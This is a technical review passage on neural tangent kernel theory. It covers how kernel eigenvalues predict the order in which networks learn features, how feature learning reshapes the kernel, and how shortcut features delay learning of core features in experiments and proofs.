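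and divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. Here $\alpha$ is the scaling constant of Chizat and colleagues. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary training. At $\alpha=100$, the network stays close to its linearization. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the kernel and the last hidden layer's features hardly changed at this setting, and almost every ReLU unit stayed on or off as it had been at the start.

To find out whether ordinary training favoured particular examples, George and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often other networks classified them correctly without having trained on them, then split the images into ten groups. Because ordinary training was faster overall, they compared the two runs at points where their average training loss was equal. Both versions of ResNet-18 learned the easy groups first, but the gap between easy and hard groups was larger in ordinary training.

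They then gave 15% of the training images random wrong labels. At first, both networks learned only the correctly labelled images, and the loss on the mislabelled ones rose. The linearized network began to memorize the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to about 1.5, compared with about 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes. The ordinary network began at about 1.25, so it had learned more of the regular pattern by then. It also reached a lower test loss.

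A preference for easy examples helps when the hard ones have wrong labels, but it can hurt when the hard ones are those where a shortcut fails. George and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 CelebA images, in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. In both experiments, they compared $\alpha=100$ with $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Features change more at $\alpha=0.5$ than in ordinary training.

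Early in training, the linearized network had the highest accuracy on test sets balanced across the four groups. When the networks were equally accurate on the examples that fit the shortcut, the linearized one was more accurate on those that did not. Later, the accuracies of the three runs converged, and on Waterbirds the two less linear runs ended slightly ahead. A fixed kernel would therefore underestimate how strongly an ordinary network favours the shortcut at first, but these runs show no lasting disadvantage from feature learning.

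The learning rate did not explain the label-noise result. With $\alpha=1$, George and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.000001. At equal training progress, the networks had memorized wrong labels to nearly the same extent, at least in the first part of training.

### Smaller time ratios and sharper separation

These results can be reconciled with those of Karkada and colleagues, in which feature learning reduced the ratio between learning times. George and colleagues exactly solved a model that shows how. It is a linear regression in which each coefficient is half the square of a trainable weight. When the initial weight is small, a coefficient changes very slowly at first, then grows rapidly and levels off. Under a fixed kernel, every mode makes progress from the start.

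Take two modes whose kernel eigenvalues are initially 100 and 1, and give the label an equal component on each. Let both coefficients start at 0.0001. The solution gives the following comparison:

| | Linearized training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn 90% of the weak mode, relative to the strong mode | 100 | 12.5 |
| Fraction of the weak mode learned when the strong mode reaches 90% | 2.3% | 0.02% |

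In ordinary training, the weak mode finishes much sooner relative to the strong one than it does with a fixed kernel, but it has made almost no progress when the strong mode is nearly complete. The strong mode therefore dominates early predictions even more than it does with a fixed kernel. Apart from a logarithmic factor, learning times in this model also follow the square-root law that Karkada and colleagues measured.

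The predicted order can also fail in this model. Let $\mu$ be a mode's eigenvalue in the kernel of the inputs and $y_\mu$ the label's component on that mode. If all the weights start equal, the linearized model learns the mode at a rate proportional to $\mu$. In ordinary training, the rate is proportional to $\sqrt\mu\,y_\mu$, again apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose one mode has $\mu=4$ and $y_\mu=0.5$, and another has $\mu=1$ and $y_\mu=4$. The linearized model learns the first mode four times as fast as the second, but ordinary training learns the second about four times as fast as the first.

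Neither Karkada and colleagues' experiment nor the one with relabelled CIFAR-10 images could reveal such a reversal, because every target had the same overall size. In a real task, the label's projection on one mode may be much larger than on another, so the kernel's eigenvalues alone can't guarantee the order of learning.

### How much the kernel changes

Most of the direct measurements of kernel change discussed here date from 2020 to 2023 and concern image classifiers that are small by current standards. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the empirical NTK of a ResNet-20 during 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices at two times as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so multiplying the kernel by a constant did not count as a change.

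The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three passes through the data, then at a slower, steady rate. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions in learning rate did not cause it. The early period also had a lasting effect on the solution. Fort and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained them on the data in different orders. The copies reached separate regions of low loss if they were made at the start of training, but the same region if they were made after a few passes.

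Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, questioned the idea of a fast phase followed by a slow one. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, extracted its kernel at various times, and fitted each kernel to the full training set. The kernel stayed nearly constant for about the first half of a pass. After that, its test error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes for most of training, meaning that each doubling of training time reduced the error by the same factor. On ordinary axes this looks like fast progress that then slows, so Vyas and colleagues consider their result compatible with the earlier measurements.

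During that first half pass, the network behaved much like a model trained with the initial kernel. The initial kernel may therefore describe reasonably well what a network learns first, including an easy shortcut. It is less likely to describe the slow corrections that come later.

The kernel also changes in a direction that favors the function being learned. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a LeNet to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. During training, the kernel's top 50 modes captured a growing share of the labels' squared norm. They then trained a LeNet on the 500th mode of its initial kernel and measured $\alpha$ for the first 1,000 initial modes before and after training. $\alpha$ grew far more for the target than for any other mode, and the ranking of the others changed little. Training therefore made the target much easier to learn while preserving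 most of the kernel's initial order.

### Whether the final function is the same

The initial kernel predicts the order of learning much better than it predicts the final function. Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 normally, replaced it with its linear approximation partway through, and continued training the linear model. When they switched after three or four passes through the training data, the test error was at most a third of that of a model that was linear from the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes, the linear model matched ordinary training.

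Vyas and colleagues compared how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They fitted each model's error to a power of the number of examples. The table lists the exponents and the effect each implies for ten times as much data.

| Model | Exponent | Test error after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.307 | 49% of its earlier value |
| NTK of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 61% |
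| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 65% |
| Empirical NTK after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 79% |
| Empirical NTK after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 80% |

The network's advantage over both initial kernels therefore grows with the amount of data. The kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000, but both improved slowly when Vyas and colleagues kept each kernel fixed and fitted it to more examples.

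Vyas and colleagues ran kernel regression on a network's training images, using a kernel extracted from the fully trained network, and got nearly the same accuracy as the network. But obtaining that kernel requires training the network, which limits how much anyone can predict before training about the shortcuts the network will finally use.

Changes to the kernel during training can help or hurt accuracy on new images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 400th mode of its initial kernel and compared it with linear models using its initial and final kernels. The network and the final-kernel model fitted the training labels much faster than the initial-kernel model, but were much less accurate on new images. Within a few steps, the kernel had adapted to the training labels in a way that did not carry over to other images. When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10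 classes from the rest, adaptation greatly improved some networks' accuracy. The gain over the linear models appeared mostly with larger training sets.

### Width and learning rate

Very large widths bring a network closer to the initial kernel's prediction, but in Vyas and colleagues' experiments they did so by making it less accurate. Their convolutional network had almost the same exponent at widths of 16 and 1,024 channels (0.276 and 0.279), well above the infinite network's 0.213. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it towards that of the infinite NTK.

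Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested a condition for staying close to linear. Let $J$ be the matrix of weight gradients for all training examples, $J_0$ its value at initialization, and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. The condition is

$$\frac{3\,\|J-J_0\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\le\frac12$$

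for all weights within a certain distance of their initial values. A two-layer ReLU network trained on 16 examples violated it at every width they tried, up to ten million units. A convolutional network on 400 CIFAR-10 images exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude. The theory explains why width helps so little, since the change in $J$ shrinks only as the sixth root of the width. A network a million times as wide therefore reduces it only tenfold.

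This is weaker evidence against kernel predictions than it may appear. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for guaranteeing fast convergence under another training method, natural gradient descent. Wenger and colleagues also moved the weights in random directions, whereas training moves them along a particular path. A network could therefore violate the condition and still stay close to its linearization during training. Wenger and colleagues did not test the order in which networks learn different functions.

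A small learning rate can also bring a network closer to the kernel regime, but it does not ensure a fixed kernel at ordinary widths. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that the test error approached that of the corresponding NTK when the learning rate was small enough, while larger rates led to feature learning. But Fort and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 trained at a very low rate still outperformed a copy linearized during the first few passes through the data. In George and colleagues' experiment, training with a learning rate of 0.000001 changed the kernel more than setting $\alpha$ to 100.

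### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a new task. The kernel approximation has a better chance here because it can use the pretrained network's own kernel, which already reflects learned features. If the initial output is zero, a linearized model that learns a target with projections $c_i$ must move its weights by a distance given by

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2=\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

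where $\theta_0$ now stands for the pretrained weights. If pretraining has made the relevant eigenvalues 100 times larger, the weights need to move only a tenth as far, so the linear approximation is more likely to remain accurate. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore expect the approximation to work best when the new task resembles the old one. For an unrelated task, the pretrained kernel may offer no such advantage.

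Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They extended the NTK to the Adam optimizer and studied 14 language tasks with few labelled examples. Fine-tuning often behaved like training with a fixed kernel when they used a prompt to turn the task into predicting a missing word. Such a prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, and the weights should move least when the two are similar. But the approximation did not hold for every task, and success with few examples does not imply success with many. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network on another task, among the uses of the empirical NTK.

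George and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment shows that pretraining alone does not make the approximation exact. Their ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights with a new output layer, but it still favoured the background more strongly at first under ordinary fine-tuning than under nearly linear fine-tuning. When Wenger and colleagues trained wide convolutional networks fully on each task in a sequence of image tasks, the total change in the weights remained large even at widths beyond those used in practice.

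If the approximation does hold, the relevant eigenvalues are those of the pretrained network's empirical NTK, so pixel variance and polynomial degree may be poor guides to the order of learning. In Lim and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, pretraining on ImageNet made the animal more available than the shortcut, although the images had not changed.

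## How does the order change when the kernel changes during training?

A network with one input and two weights is enough to reproduce the square-root law that Karkada and colleagues measured. When both weights train, each grows faster as the other grows, and the learning time depends on the input's standard deviation rather than its variance.

### Why two layers give a square root

Let the input $x$ have variance $\gamma$, and let the target be $x/\sqrt\gamma$, which has variance one. The network computes $f(x)=abx$, so $a$ is its first layer and $b$ its second. Write $u=\sqrt\gamma\,ab$ for the fraction of the target that the network has learned. The squared-error loss is then $\tfrac12(1-u)^2$, and gradient descent with $\eta=1$ gives

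$$\frac{da}{dt}=\sqrt\gamma\,b\,(1-u),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\sqrt\gamma\,a\,(1-u),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\gamma\,(a^2+b^2)\,(1-u).$$

The empirical NTK is $(a^2+b^2)\,xx'$, and its eigenvalue is $\gamma(a^2+b^2)$. The last equation is therefore the exponential law with an eigenvalue that can change during training. If $a^2+b^2$ hardly changes, the learning time is proportional to $1/\gamma$.

Now start both weights at the same small value $\epsilon$. They stay equal, so $a^2+b^2=2ab=2u/\sqrt\gamma$, and

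$$\frac{du}{dt}=2\sqrt\gamma\;u\,(1-u),\qquad t_{1/2}\approx\frac{1}{2\sqrt\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the network has learned half the target. Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is proportional to $\gamma^{-1/2}$.

The fixed-kernel rate has two factors of $\sqrt\gamma$. Only the factor from the covariance between input and target sets the rate of exponential growth here. The factor from the size of the input affects only how far the weights have to grow, which enters through the logarithm. During training, the kernel's eigenvalue rises from $2\epsilon^2\gamma$ to $2\sqrt\gamma$, so a hundredfold gap between two eigenvalues at the start becomes tenfold once the network has learned both targets.

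With $\epsilon=0.01$, the network has learned half the target by $t\approx4.6$ for $\gamma=1$ and by $t\approx58$ for $\gamma=0.01$. The second time is 12.5 times the first, and this ratio approaches 10 as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

As in George and colleagues' model, the network stays on a plateau and then learns suddenly. For $\gamma=1$, it has learned less than 10% of the target at $t=3.5$ and more than 90% at $t=5.8$.

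Whether a network is lazy or rich can depend on the feature it is learning. Under these equations $a^2-b^2$ stays constant, so if $a$ starts at $A$ and $b$ at zero, the kernel grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4/(\gamma A^4)}$ during training. With the same initial weights ($A=2$), the kernel grows by 12% for the high-variance input ($\gamma=1$), which is nearly lazy, and fivefold for the low-variance input ($\gamma=0.01$), which is rich.

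Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the corresponding equations for two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs, assuming whitened inputs. Their solutions range from the exponential curves of lazy training to the sigmoidal curves of rich training. A network's place in this range depends on both the overall size of the weights and their relative size in the two layers.

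### Comparison with the measured law

The two-weight model is only a possible explanation of the measured law. The appendix of Karkada and colleagues reports measured exponents but doesn't derive them.

The model explains why depth left the exponent unchanged. With $L\ge3$ weights in a row, all starting at $\epsilon$, the plateau lasts about $1/\big((L-2)\sqrt\gamma\,\epsilon^{L-2}\big)$, which depends on $\gamma$ in the same way. The model matches the constant in front less well. Deeper models take longer when $\epsilon$ is small, whereas Karkada and colleagues found that shallower networks took longer. The model also doesn't explain the exponent of about 0.4 that they found when they scaled the output down strongly, because the logarithm makes the dependence on $\gamma$ slightly steeper than a square root, and an exponent of 0.4 is shallower.

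Their targets also included quadratic and cubic functions, which a linear network can't represent. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, extended the argument to these targets by replacing the hidden layer's nonlinearity with an explicit list of polynomials. Their model has one weight $a_i$ for each input coordinate and one output weight $b$ for each polynomial. For a single Hermite polynomial with degrees $\alpha_i$, the loss is

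$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\tilde c\,b\prod_i a_i^{\alpha_i}\Big)^2,\qquad \tilde c=\sqrt{c_{|\alpha|}\textstyle\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}}.$$

The quantity $\tilde c$ is the square root of the eigenvalue in the Hermite formula. For a linear target, it replaces $\sqrt\gamma$, and the learning time is $\frac{1}{\tilde c}\ln\frac{2}{\sqrt{\tilde c}\,a_0}$ when every $a_i$ starts at $a_0$ and $b$ starts at zero.

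For higher degrees, Turnbull and colleagues obtain learning times proportional to $1/(\tilde c\,a_0^{|\alpha|-1})$. The model's kernel at initialization has eigenvalue $\lambda=\tilde c^2a_0^{2|\alpha|}$, so these times are proportional to $a_0/\sqrt\lambda$. The constant is 1.1 for the quadratic polynomial in one coordinate, 1.6 for a product of two coordinates and 1.0 for a product of three. The square-root law therefore covers all these degrees with nearly the same constant, and degree adds little penalty beyond its effect on $\lambda$. A constant target takes a time of $1/\lambda$, because it involves only the output weight and has no second weight to speed up learning.

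In tests on 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network with 8,192 hidden units matched the predicted training times very well for linear targets but deviated slightly for quadratic functions of high-variance inputs. Turnbull and colleagues did not test cubic targets because the predicted times were too long. They also stress that no rigorous chain of approximations connects their model to the network.

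### Learning several features

In a network with several outputs, the plateaus and sudden rises can follow one another. Dominé and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues with showing in 2014 that deep linear networks learn the largest singular values first. These are the singular values of the matrix of covariances between inputs and outputs. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, give the time at which a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs begins to learn a component with singular value $s$ as

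$$t_s=\frac1s\,\ln\frac{s}{u_0^2},$$

where $u_0$ measures the size of the initial weights.

If $u_0^2=10^{-6}$, a component with $s=3$ begins at $t\approx5$ and one with $s=1$ at $t\approx14$. A fixed linear kernel would learn both at the same rate, since whitening gives all input directions the same eigenvalue, so the order here comes from the labels. The initial kernel reflects only the input's variance, while the covariance between input and output also reflects how strongly the two are related.

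When several features contribute to the same output, learning one can shorten the plateau for the next. Suppose a two-layer linear network with many hidden units learns $z_1+z_2$, where $z_1$ comes from an input of variance 1 and $z_2$ from an independent input of variance 0.01. If the network learns $z_2$ alone, it is halfway there at $t\approx58$, as above. If it learns the sum, it reaches the halfway point for $z_2$ at about $t=24$, according to a numerical solution with initial weights of the same size. The network has already built up its output weights while learning $z_1$, so the weights on the second input then grow quickly.

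The square-root law therefore does not necessarily give the interval between two features learned together, and Turnbull and colleagues exclude targets such as $z_1+z_2$ from their model.

The law also has an exception. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studies how long a one-hidden-layer ReLU network takes to memorize its training examples when it learns to remove noise from data. To memorize them, the network learns functions concentrated around individual examples, and the predicted learning time is inversely proportional to the kernel's eigenvalue. The measured time followed this prediction both in the kernel regime and under a feature-learning initialization. Shared output weights might explain this, since the network learns the general pattern before it memorizes examples.

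### How the kernel turns towards the target

With many inputs, the kernel can change its modes as well as its size. For a two-layer linear network $f(x)=a^\top Wx$, the NTK is

$$K(x,x')=x^\top W^\top W x'+\|a\|^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

The second term weights all input directions equally, but the first depends on what the hidden layer has learned. Suppose the inputs are whitened and the target is $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a unit vector. The gradient then changes $W$ only along $\beta$. Atanasov and colleagues showed that, from small initial weights, the kernel becomes proportional to $x^\top(\beta\beta^\top+I)\,x'$. The eigenvalue for the target's direction is then twice that of any other direction, or $L$ times in a linear network with $L$ layers. Kernel alignment is this shift of the kernel's large eigenvalues towards useful directions. Atanasov and colleagues measure it with the same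 formula as Lim and colleagues' availability, applied to the target values.

If the inputs aren't whitened, the kernel can first align with a shortcut. Early in training, $W$ aligns with $\Sigma\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance. In the two-feature example with inputs $3z$ and $y$, $\Sigma\beta$ is $(2.4,\,1)$, although the solution $\beta=(0,\,1)$ doesn't use $z$. Up to scale, the initial kernel is $9zz'+yy'$. Early alignment raises the coefficient of $zz'$ to about 16.7, but that of $yy'$ only to about 1.15.

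As the output grows, $W$ has to turn again, and the final kernel is $9zz'+2yy'$. The ratio of its two eigenvalues is about 17, down from 29 in the initial kernel. The changing kernel therefore favours the shortcut more strongly at first, then makes the slow correction somewhat easier.

### Silent alignment

In some cases, the kernel finishes aligning with the target before the network's output changes noticeably, which Atanasov and colleagues call silent alignment. In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, the kernel aligns after a time of about $1/s$, while the loss starts to fall at about $\frac1s\ln(s/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the initial weights. Reducing $\sigma$ therefore delays the fall in loss without delaying the alignment.

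After alignment, the kernel keeps its shape and only grows. This growth has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so it doesn't change where training ends. The network's output was close to zero while the kernel was changing shape, so the earlier kernels contribute almost nothing to the final function. The trained network is therefore the kernel regression solution for its final NTK, up to an error that vanishes as $\sigma$ goes to zero. This holds even though training is rich and the data shaped that kernel.

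If the network has several outputs, the effect requires the weakest component to align before the network learns the strongest one, so a large spread in singular values can prevent it. In networks with three or more layers, shrinking $\sigma$ slows alignment and learning by the same factor, but Atanasov and colleagues still found in experiments that alignment came first.

They also trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The kernel had aligned by $t\approx50$, well before the loss began to fall at about $t=300$. Kernel regression with the final NTK closely reproduced the network's predictions on new images, while regression with the initial NTK did not. A wide residual network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern.

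Whitening removes the differences in variance that can make a shortcut easy to learn, so these experiments don't represent the usual shortcut problem. When Atanasov and colleagues used less strongly whitened CIFAR-10 images, the kernel kept changing direction while the loss fell. The trained network then differed from kernel regression with its final NTK, although the final NTK still predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial NTK did.

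In linear networks, alignment changes the timing of learning but not the final function. Atanasov and colleagues show that, for a two-layer linear network started from very small weights, kernel regression gives the same solution with the NTK from any point in training. The shortcut in the two-feature example therefore still disappears under this kind of feature learning. In a nonlinear network, the changing kernel can also alter the final function.

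### Targets that build on one another

Nonlinear networks can also learn features in a different order from the one a fixed kernel predicts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of a $d$-dimensional input whose coordinates are independent and equal to $\pm1$:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

The targets $h_1$ and $h_2$ both depend on three coordinates, and which three isn't known in advance. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike gives $z_1z_2z_3$ the same eigenvalue in both targets. But a two-layer network can learn $h_2$, though not $h_1$, from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

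To see why, let $u_i$ be a hidden unit's weight on coordinate $z_i$ and $\sigma$ its activation function. When $d$ is large, the initial weights on the three relevant coordinates are close to zero. While the output is still small, the weights grow at a rate proportional to the average of $h(z)\,\sigma'(u\cdot z)\,z_i$. For $h_2$, the leading terms give

$$\frac{du_1}{dt}\propto\sigma'(0),\qquad \frac{du_2}{dt}\propto\sigma''(0)\,u_1,\qquad \frac{du_3}{dt}\propto\sigma'''(0)\,u_1u_2.$$

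The term $z_1$ makes $u_1$ grow, which lets $z_1z_2$ act on $u_2$. Once $u_1$ and $u_2$ have both grown, $z_1z_2z_3$ can act on $u_3$. For $h_1$, each weight's growth rate contains the product of the other two, so all three stay near zero.

Abbe and colleagues call a target a merged staircase if its terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new coordinate. They proved that a target must have this property to be learned from a number of examples proportional to $d$, and that the property is sufficient for almost all choices of the terms' coefficients. One exception is $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$. Swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves this target unchanged, so the weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ stay equal and the network can't learn to pair $z_3$ with $z_1$ rather than $z_2$. The sufficiency proofs assume that the two layers are trained one after the other. In a simulation with 100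 inputs and 100 hidden units that trained both layers together, the network learned a four-step staircase in order of increasing degree.

Adding the separate term $z_5z_6$ to that four-step staircase reverses the kernel's ranking. The table compares how many examples a fixed kernel needs with what the network can learn when the number of examples is proportional to $d$.

| Term | Fixed kernel | Two-layer network with order $d$ examples |
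|---|---|---|
| $z_5z_6$, with no lower-degree term to build on | order $d^2$ | not learned |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$, the last step of the staircase | order $d^4$ | learned |

The kernel gives $z_5z_6$ a larger eigenvalue than the staircase's last term because $z_5z_6$ has a lower degree. In the network, the weights on $z_5$ would have to grow before those on $z_6$ could, and vice versa, while learning the staircase's earlier terms has already prepared the weights for its last term. The network can therefore learn a feature early, even if the kernel ranks it as very hard, when easier features lead up to it.

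Turnbull and colleagues also saw these steps with Gaussian inputs. Their model roughly predicted the loss curves of two- and three-term staircases, including the approximate times of the sudden drops. The steps appeared only when the inputs' variances were very different. In the two-term case, $z_1$ came from an input with about a thousand times the variance of the other.

### Sample needs on a matching task

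The advantage in sample size also appears in tasks other than staircases. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell whether two random vectors of dimension $d$ were the same. They drew all training pairs from a fixed set of $L$ vectors and tested the networks on new vectors.

A rich network needed few training vectors, and $d$ had no effect on its accuracy. A lazy network needed many more, and its accuracy depended strongly on $d$. According to the theory, the number of vectors a lazy network needs grows at worst in proportion to $d^2$.

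The difference comes from the hidden weights. In the rich network, each unit's weights on the two vectors became nearly equal or nearly opposite. Units with opposite weights output zero whenever the two vectors are identical, even if those vectors were not in the training data. The lazy network's weights stayed close to their random initial values, so it needed many training vectors to approximate the comparison.

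These differences are larger than those on photographs, where Vyas and colleagues found that the network's error fell only moderately faster than the initial kernel's as the amount of data grew. The artificial tasks have a simple hidden structure that a network can find, while photographs may have less of it or structure that is harder to find.

### Which parts of the eigenvalue account survive

The equation for the residual remains exact when the kernel changes. At each moment, the error in a mode of the current kernel shrinks at a rate proportional to that mode's current eigenvalue. The eigenvalues at initialization are less informative, but they can still rank separate targets of equal size by learning time, which often scales as the inverse square root of the eigenvalue. Predicting the order of features learned together also requires each feature's covariance with the label and the weights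 the network has already built up for other features.

Describing the final function requires a different kernel from the initial one, and a single reshaped kernel may not be enough. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) considers data in several clusters, where the target depends on a different input direction in each cluster. It proves that kernel regression keeps a nonzero error on this target even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of the input dimension. The same is true of a kernel that first learns to stretch the input space, because it must apply the same stretching to every cluster.

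Hidden units can avoid this constraint by specializing in different directions. Turnbull and colleagues observed this in a network trained on a sum of two quadratic functions, where about 500 of 8,000 hidden units became far more active than the rest. The loss fell earlier than their model predicted, probably because the model treats all hidden units alike.

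## Do predictions about shortcuts hold in networks that learn features?

The kernel account predicts that a network learns an easy shortcut before the core feature and that the shortcut delays learning of the core feature. The shortcut's survival should depend on the loss, the noise and the number of conflicting examples. Hermann and colleagues found in their availability experiments that ordinary networks favour the easier of two features. A stricter test uses a core feature that a network can learn efficiently only by changing its hidden units, because a fixed kernel describes that kind of learning worst.

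### A linear shortcut and an XOR signal

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed such a case. Each input has $d$ coordinates equal to $\pm1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, $y=-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. No linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ predicts the label. The third coordinate, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals $y$ except on a fraction $\pi$ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are random noise.

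Like $z_5z_6$ in the previous section, XOR is a product of two coordinates with no lower-degree term to build on, so a fixed kernel needs about $d^2$ examples to learn it. The shortcut is a single coordinate and has a much larger eigenvalue. A network needs slightly more than order $d$ examples to learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar build on Margalit Glasgow's proof that, without a shortcut, a two-layer ReLU network learns XOR from about $d$ examples times a power of $\log d$.

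LaBonte and Muthukumar add the shortcut and train both layers on cross-entropy with online stochastic gradient descent, which uses a fresh batch at every step. Their main theorem assumes small initial weights, batches much larger than $d$, and a $\pi$ that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows (they call this last condition maximal correlation). After about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, it classifies, with high probability, nearly all agreeing examples correctly and nearly all conflicting ones wrongly. For at least this long, the shortcut cancels the advantage of feature learning on XOR.

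### Phase I: the shortcut gets ahead

Consider one hidden unit with output weight $a$ and first-layer weights $w$. While the network's output is small, every example pulls equally hard, and the unit's weight on the shortcut follows approximately

$$\frac{dw_3}{dt}=\eta\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)a,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\eta\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)w_3.$$

The two-weight network in the previous section follows the same equations early in training. At the start, the output weight $a$ has size $\epsilon$, while $w_3$ is only about $\epsilon/\sqrt d$. So $w_3$ quickly takes the sign of $a$, and then both grow exponentially.

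The weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ grow much more slowly at first. A ReLU unit is linear on either side of its threshold, and XOR is uncorrelated with any linear function of $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise. The unit can therefore learn XOR only from inputs close enough to its threshold for $x_1$ and $x_2$ to switch it on or off. At the start, about $1/\sqrt d$ of inputs are that close, so the XOR weights begin growing about $\sqrt d$ times more slowly than the shortcut weight. By the end of this phase, the sign of $x_3$ determines almost every prediction.

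This part of the proof does not need maximal correlation. It also holds when $\pi$ is a constant, such as 0.1.

### Phase II: the shortcut suppresses the core feature

Once the shortcut dominates, agreeing examples have a margin of about $m$ and conflicting ones about $-m$. Let $h(m)=1/(1+e^m)$ again be the pull of an example under cross-entropy. The agreeing examples strengthen the shortcut and the conflicting ones weaken it, so its weight grows at a rate proportional to

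$$(1-\pi)\,h(m)-\pi\,h(-m)=h(m)-\pi.$$

With maximal correlation, this stays positive throughout the period that the theorem covers. The shortcut keeps growing, though ever more slowly.

Two effects hinder the learning of XOR. The first is gradient starvation, which also occurs in kernel models: the agreeing examples contribute less to the gradient as their margin grows. Penalizing large outputs, as spectral decoupling does, should weaken this effect. The second effect has no counterpart under a fixed kernel. When $w_3$ is large, the shortcut alone determines whether a unit is on or off, so hardly any inputs lie near the unit's threshold. Units that have learned the shortcut can therefore barely detect XOR.

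### When the correlation is weaker

If $\pi$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the shortcut stops growing when $h(m)=\pi$, at a margin of $\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, which is 2.2 for $\pi=0.1$. The conflicting examples still contribute large gradients at that point, and XOR may catch up.

The evidence for this is preliminary. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that when $\pi$ was large enough, several units picked up XOR around step 500. In wider networks with large $\pi$, the margin on conflicting examples eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly. The shortcut remained, mostly in different units from those that carried XOR.

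They also solved an idealized model of a single unit that starts with the shortcut at its equilibrium. In this model, the XOR weight grows exponentially at rate $2\pi(1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. The table shows the predictions for $\eta=1$ and an initial XOR weight of 0.001.

| Conflicting examples | Margin from the shortcut | Average pull towards XOR, relative to no shortcut | Time until XOR overtakes |
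|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 36% | 18 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19% | 27 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.4% | 571 |

In this model, XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut for any fixed $\pi$. The theorem for maximal correlation covers only a limited number of steps, so it doesn't prove that the shortcut stays ahead. Nobody has yet proved for the full network that XOR overtakes the shortcut at constant correlation.

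### How much a shortcut slows the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested a wider range of features experimentally in *Complexity Matters*. They built the core and shortcut features from separate sets of $\pm1$ coordinates. Some features were parities, the product of all the coordinates in the set, and others were thresholded staircases, the sign of a sum such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. Both kinds are harder to learn at higher degree. They trained two-layer networks of 100 hidden units with cross-entropy loss on fresh data.

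Simpler shortcuts slowed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed it noticeably. As the shortcut's correlation with the label grew stronger, the delay changed little at first, then rose steeply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With limited data, the delay led to lower accuracy.

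To explain the delay, Qiu and colleagues assume that part of the network already makes the best possible prediction from the shortcut alone, while the rest still outputs almost nothing. The gradient towards the core feature is then $4\pi(1-\pi)$ times what it would be without the correlation (third column of the table above). This factor also explains part of the steep rise, since it falls from 0.84 when 30% of examples conflict to 0.04 when 1% do.

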